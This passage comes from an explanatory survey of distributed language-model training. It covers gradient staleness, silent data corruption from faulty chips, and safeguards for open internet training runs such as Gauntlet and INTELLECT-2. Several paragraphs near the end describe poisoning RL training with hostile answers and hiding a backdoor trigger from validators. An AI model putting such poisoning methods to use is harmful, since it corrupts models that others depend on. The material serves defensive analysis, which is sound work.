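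The bias becomes permanent if the system drops late answers or gives them less weight. In a separate test with a fixed model, Li and colleagues found that prompts the model answered less accurately tended to have staler answers, so a filter based on lag alone removes more of the hard problems. Training with such a filter reached a higher reward than synchronous training but a lower benchmark accuracy, 39.2% against 41.1%. They suggest that part of the higher reward came from easier training data. Tighter clipping of stale tokens could have a similar but milder effect, because it reduces the contribution of answers that took a long time to write.

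### Where practice departs from the theorems

The convergence rates for plain SGD don't cover Adam. Adam divides each parameter's momentum by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a parameter usually moves by about the step size η or less per update. This limits how far the model can move during a delay, even if gradient length is unbounded. But the updates don't necessarily shrink as the gradients do, so the error from staleness may persist near a flat point until η falls. For Muon, Zmushko and colleagues prove a convergence bound in which the extra error from delay shrinks with the step size. They assume that on the straight line from any model to the best one, the loss never exceeds the linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Nobody has shown that this holds for language models.

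Many of the theorems also set the step size using the smoothness constant L, which is unknown for a large language model. Developers instead try several step sizes, often on smaller models. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the loss from delay hardly changed among step sizes near the best one. The results of Song and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs more care, because a step size that works at one delay can make training collapse at twice that delay.

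Most of the rates in the theorems assume a step size that is fixed or depends on the delay. In pretraining, the step size typically rises during a warmup phase and then falls. Zmushko and colleagues found that a longer warmup slightly reduced the harm from delay, while how the step size later fell made little difference for the optimizers that tolerate delay better. Removing the delay at the end of training hardly helped, possibly because the step size was already low.

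Reinforcement learning departs further from the theory because the model generates its own training data. The standard theorems assume a fixed loss and gradients that are correct on average for the copy of the model used to compute them. When answers are stale, an older copy of the model generated them and a newer copy is used to compute the gradient. Each update also changes which answers the system will generate next.

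The theorems also describe how the error falls as the number of updates T grows, but a real run has a fixed number of updates. The 10-billion-parameter model trained for about 50,000. If all unknown constants equal 1, the noise term of 1/√T is about 0.0045, and the staleness term of τ/T is more than 200 times smaller. For 300 updates of reinforcement learning at a delay of 16, the two terms are almost equal, at 0.058 and 0.053. The true constants could change these figures a lot, but the comparison suggests one reason why pretraining tolerates delay better than reinforcement learning does.

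A short test can also miss a failure. Song and colleagues' run with S = 32 and η = 10^(−7) collapsed only after 320 updates, so it would have seemed stable in a test of 300. With the same S and η = 8 · 10^(−8), training ran for about 1,400 updates without collapsing. They therefore recommend using short runs to find the approximate limit, then testing the chosen settings for the full length of the real run.

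## Who could corrupt the gradients of a large training run, and what protects it?

In a company's own cluster, the documented source of false gradients is silent data corruption by faulty chips. Some newer training runs accept gradients from anyone on the internet, so participants may skip the work, copy it from others or try to damage the model. The two settings need different checks because a dishonest participant can adapt to a check, while a faulty chip doesn't.

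### How often chips miscalculate

*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in a thousand chips in Google's data centres silently corrupts results. Meta (2025) gives the same rate for its own devices, compared with about one in a million for errors from radiation. Factory tests miss these chips, and many of them cause errors only later. Of the machines with defective chips that Google found on one of its server platforms, it caught 12% by testing before deployment and the rest when they were already in service.

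Mitra and colleagues also added checks to thousands of training jobs on accelerators they knew to be defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days of checking. If 10 of a cluster's 10,000 chips had this error rate, a wrong output would occur every four to five days. This estimate is rough because half of the defective chips produce errors more often than the median and operators remove the ones they catch.

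Reports from actual training runs give rates of the same order of magnitude. The estimate above of one event every week or two comes from *Gemini* (2023). Meta attributed six interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent corruption. For a later run, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected corruption, and that 6% of these repeats confirmed a hardware error. That is about one corrupted step in 6,700, not counting any that raised no suspicion.

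### From a wrong number to a wrong update

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the model's predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient. A wrong number in the backward pass distorts the gradient directly, while one in the forward pass does so indirectly, by distorting the predictions. The workers then average their gradients, so every copy of the model makes the same wrong update. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the average hides which worker caused the error. In one case, finding the faulty machines took more than eight hours of stress tests.

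Most of these errors are small. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* compared 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for silent corruption with healthy machines running identical training. The largest error in any step was 5.1% of the gradient's length. If the machine that produced it were one of 1,000 workers, the error in the average would be about 0.005%. During pretraining, the faulty and healthy machines had nearly identical losses, although their parameters kept drifting apart.

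Fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters also went well on most of the faulty machines. On one, however, the loss jumped near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong in a reading test on which the healthy machine's model scored 91%. On two others, the loss jumped earlier and training recovered. As in *Game of Threads*, damage near the end was worse because few or no correct updates followed it.

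In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent, which sets a number's order of magnitude, had a measurable effect. Exponent flips in the backward pass raised the gradient's length from about 2 to between 100 and 10^19, and sometimes to infinity. Those in the forward pass hardly changed the final loss.

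The loss depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, and 4.33 with one in a hundred. At one in a thousand, which is still several times the confirmed rate in *Gemini 2.5*, the loss was again 4.30. Real faults may differ, though. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in a GPU's circuits and found that single-bit flips were only a minority of the bit errors.

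### What alarms and clipping miss

In language-model training, the trainer usually clips the averaged gradient to a maximum length. This limits the effect of a huge false value but also shrinks the correct part of the gradient to almost nothing. Suppose the correct gradient has length 1, the limit is 1, and a fault adds 1,000,000 to one entry. After clipping, that entry makes up almost the entire gradient, and every other entry is about a millionth of its original size.

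If the fault makes the gradient's length infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by zero. Every worker's contribution to that step is lost, and the optimizer moves the model by momentum alone. Altenbernd and colleagues found that without clipping, one such gradient could stop training completely, because Adam divides each step by a measure of gradient size, which had become infinite.

One defence against faults is to watch for sudden jumps in the size of the updates, together with jumps in the gradient's length, and repeat any flagged step. In the largest model tested, faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26. The monitoring slowed training by about 1%. The test didn't inject faults into the repeated steps, but a real intermittent fault could recur during one.

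An alarm based on size misses errors that never become large. Xia and colleagues found such errors in the attention layers, which compare lists of numbers called queries and keys to determine how much each word influences another. The layers convert these comparisons into shares that add up to 1, so even a badly wrong query can't produce a share above 1. These faults changed the loss only modestly at first but caused the largest changes in the final loss of any faults in the forward pass.

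Differences between the experiments may explain why this seems to contradict the finding of Altenbernd and colleagues that faults in the forward pass hardly matter. Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time. They could also detect smaller effects, because the fault-free runs they used for comparison ended with losses less than 0.0005 apart. The fault-free runs of Altenbernd and colleagues varied by about 0.006, so an effect that Xia and colleagues would count as lasting damage could be too small for them to notice.

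Xia and colleagues propose TrainSDC, which computes all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the rest of the forward pass, it measures how much each layer amplifies its input and compares every worker's value with the median of the others. For the backward pass, it multiplies the loss by a power of two so that the gradients' exponents contain more ones, which makes a flipped bit more likely to shrink a number than to enlarge it. On models with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, TrainSDC slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76% and kept the results close to those of fault-free training. Computing the queries and keys twice can miss a permanent fault, because a defective circuit could return the same wrong result both times.

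When a step looked suspicious in Google's Gemini 2.5 training run, the system immediately repeated it exactly and compared checksums from each device to find the faulty one. In earlier large runs, this search could take many hours, and Google then had to return to an earlier saved model and repeat every step since. Returning to a saved model helps only if that model is undamaged and the faulty machine has been removed. Meta warns that corrupted gradients within the normal range can go unnoticed for weeks or months, by which time many saved models contain the damage.

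The checks described so far, apart from the double computation of queries and keys, start from a visible symptom. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that also checks for errors when nothing seems wrong. It repeats randomly chosen operations when part of the circuit would otherwise be idle. This does not slow the chip, and it has found defective chips that every other test had missed. Because it checks only a random sample of operations, this method finds chips that err repeatedly but does not protect the step in which a chip first errs.

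### Paying strangers for gradients

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that anyone with an internet connection could join. The run trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters and paid participants in the currency of Bittensor, a blockchain network. A system called Gauntlet determined whose gradients to use and how much to pay for them.

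Training proceeds in rounds. Each participant publishes a compressed message Δ with its proposed change to the model x. A validator, a computer that scores the participants, then tests a few of the messages by calculating

L(x, D) − L(x − βΔ, D)

where L(x, D) is the loss on a random selection of texts D, and β is a small step size. The result is the amount by which the change would lower the loss, which is also where Zeno++ starts. These scores vary a lot from round to round, so the validator uses them only to rank the tested participants against each other and keeps a running rating of each.

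Because the messages are public, a participant could copy someone else's before the round ends. Gauntlet therefore assigns each participant different texts and checks whether that participant's message lowers the loss more on those texts than on random ones. An honest participant usually passes, but one who copies passes only about half the time, which brings that part of its score close to zero.

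Gauntlet ignores messages that arrive after a short window at the end of each round, so late gradients are treated as missing. Participants also have to send two values from each block of their model's parameters. Every update moves each parameter by one step size, so the validator can use the average difference from its own values to estimate how many updates a participant's copy is off. The limit is three updates. This bounds staleness for honest participants, but a dishonest one could report current values and still send a gradient from an old model.

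Each failed check of this kind multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so ten failures in a row reduce that part to about 6% of its original value. Payment depends on the square of the difference between the participant's score and the lowest score in the group. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, ten GPUs working as one participant would earn ten times as much as the same GPUs registered as ten participants. This discourages people from registering many times to earn more, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants to damage the model and doesn't care about the pay.

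The server scales the messages of the 15 best participants to the same length and then averages them. Without the scaling, one enormous message could ruin the model before its sender's score fell. Lidin and colleagues considered more sophisticated Byzantine defences but noted that many add a lot of computation or slow convergence. They acknowledged that Gauntlet may not detect some malicious behaviour.

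The validator tests only five participants per round, so an attacker could behave honestly until they earned a place among the best 15, then turn hostile. With 25 participants, they would contribute four false messages on average before their next test. Each message would make up only a fifteenth of the averaged update, so one attacker could do little, but eight acting together would hold a majority. A backdoor might be even harder to find, because random texts are unlikely to contain its trigger.

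### Larger open runs

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used Gauntlet in training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant needed at least eight recent data-centre GPUs. In each round, participants trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps, then sent about 1.6% of the entries of the total change in its parameters, using error feedback. The model performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta had trained in its own data centres.

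On average, 24.4 participants sent a message in each round, and the server used 16.9 of them. It rejected some because their quality was low or because the validator suspected copying. But the server also accepted at most 20 messages per round, which would exclude about four if 24 arrived every round, so the difference doesn't measure how many participants cheated. Each rejection also discarded the older entries that error feedback had saved for that message.

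Earlier training runs over the internet admitted only approved participants. Lidin and colleagues (2026) list INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, and Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, as examples. *Agora* (2026) describes a more recent open run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Its 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, could join and leave at any time. The run split the model's layers among participants, so a false result from one machine could enter the next machine's calculation before there was a complete gradient to test.

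In both Gauntlet runs, fixed rounds prevent a single registered participant from flooding the run with messages. Messages can still be withheld at two points. The validator with the largest deposit on the blockchain publishes the list of messages to use and could leave some out. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, all messages also passed through cloud storage. Lidin and colleagues (2025) describe dependence on the storage provider as a question of reliability, but a hostile provider could also hold back the gradients of chosen participants, much like the network attacker that Severi and colleagues describe.

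### Participants who send answers instead of gradients

Reinforcement learning lets outside participants contribute text, which is much smaller than a gradient. In the asynchronous system of *INTELLECT-2* (2025), machines around the world generate answers with a recent copy of the model, validators check the answers, and separate workers compute gradients from those that pass. The check, called TOPLOC, compares compact fingerprints of the calculation and takes much less time than generating the answer.

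Without such checks, hostile answers can teach honest participants' models unwanted behaviour. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) tested this in GRPO training where participants exchange answers to maths and coding problems. The attacks had success rates of up to 100% after as few as 50 updates. Robust aggregators aren't designed for this, because the honest workers compute their gradients correctly from poisoned text.

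Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. One checks how probable each answer is under the model that supposedly wrote it, and the other uses a second language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except one, in which hostile participants sent correct but needlessly long answers that wasted the others' computing time.

Even a perfect check of this kind wouldn't show which answers a participant had withheld. For illustration, take the earlier GRPO example, where 2 of 8 answers were correct and each correct answer had an advantage of about +1.73. If the participant withholds four of the wrong answers, 2 of the remaining 4 are correct, and their advantage falls to +1. Every answer that arrives is genuine, but the selection has changed the gradient. A system could make this harder by fixing the random numbers that each participant must use.

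### Three kinds of protection compared

| | Robust aggregation | Checking the computation | Admission and payment rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| False gradients | Limits the harm if hostile workers are a minority | Detects an error in any gradient it checks, even if most workers are hostile | Makes cheating less profitable or keeps strangers out |
| Late gradients | Treats them as extra disagreement between workers | Accepts them if the checker has the same old model | Reduces the pay for lateness or ignores late work |
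| Withheld gradients | No protection | No protection | Withholds pay and replaces absent workers |
| Main cost | Collecting and comparing whole gradients, slower convergence | Repeating work, exactly repeatable calculations | Scoring, payments, fewer possible participants |

In a company's cluster, robust aggregation could suppress the rare enormous gradient from a faulty chip. But GPUs usually add up their gradients while exchanging them, so no machine holds all of them separately. Collecting the separate gradients from 1,000 copies of a 10-billion-parameter model would mean moving about 20 terabytes in every step. TrainSDC's comparison with the median moves much less data because each worker contributes one number per measurement.

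Messages as sparse as those in *Covenant-72B* also rule out the coordinate-wise median, which is zero almost everywhere when participants send different entries.

Checking the computation gives the strongest guarantee against false gradients, but only for the gradients the operator checks. If the operator repeats a random 1% of a worker's gradients, a worker that always cheats still has a 37% chance of getting through 100 gradients undetected. A fine can still deter workers that cheat to save money. If cheating saves a worker one unit of cost per gradient, a fine of more than 99 units makes it unprofitable at this rate of checking, though a saboteur might be willing to pay it.

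Repeating a calculation also can't reveal poisoned data, because a worker that chooses its own texts can send the correct gradient for poisoned ones. Lidin and colleagues (2025) prefer scoring to exact checks partly so that participants can depart from the prescribed method, for instance by training on more data than required.

### How large the tested models were

The robust aggregators with convergence proofs have been tested much less on large models. In the tests with attackers described in earlier sections, the standard network for CIFAR-10 was ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, and Yang and Li all used it, and Yang and Li also tested a language task. The smaller Gauntlet model is more than 4,000 times as large as ResNet-20, and the larger one is more than 250,000 times as large.

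The proofs hold for models of any size, though some of the bounds weaken as the number of parameters grows. The skewed gradients typical of language tasks also cause problems for median-based rules.

Gauntlet, by contrast, has worked on a 72-billion-parameter model with real participants, but it relies on scores and incentives instead of a bound on the error that a given share of hostile participants can cause. Its successful runs show that it could handle the people who took part, but few of them may have had any reason to attack the model, since they could earn money by sending useful gradients.
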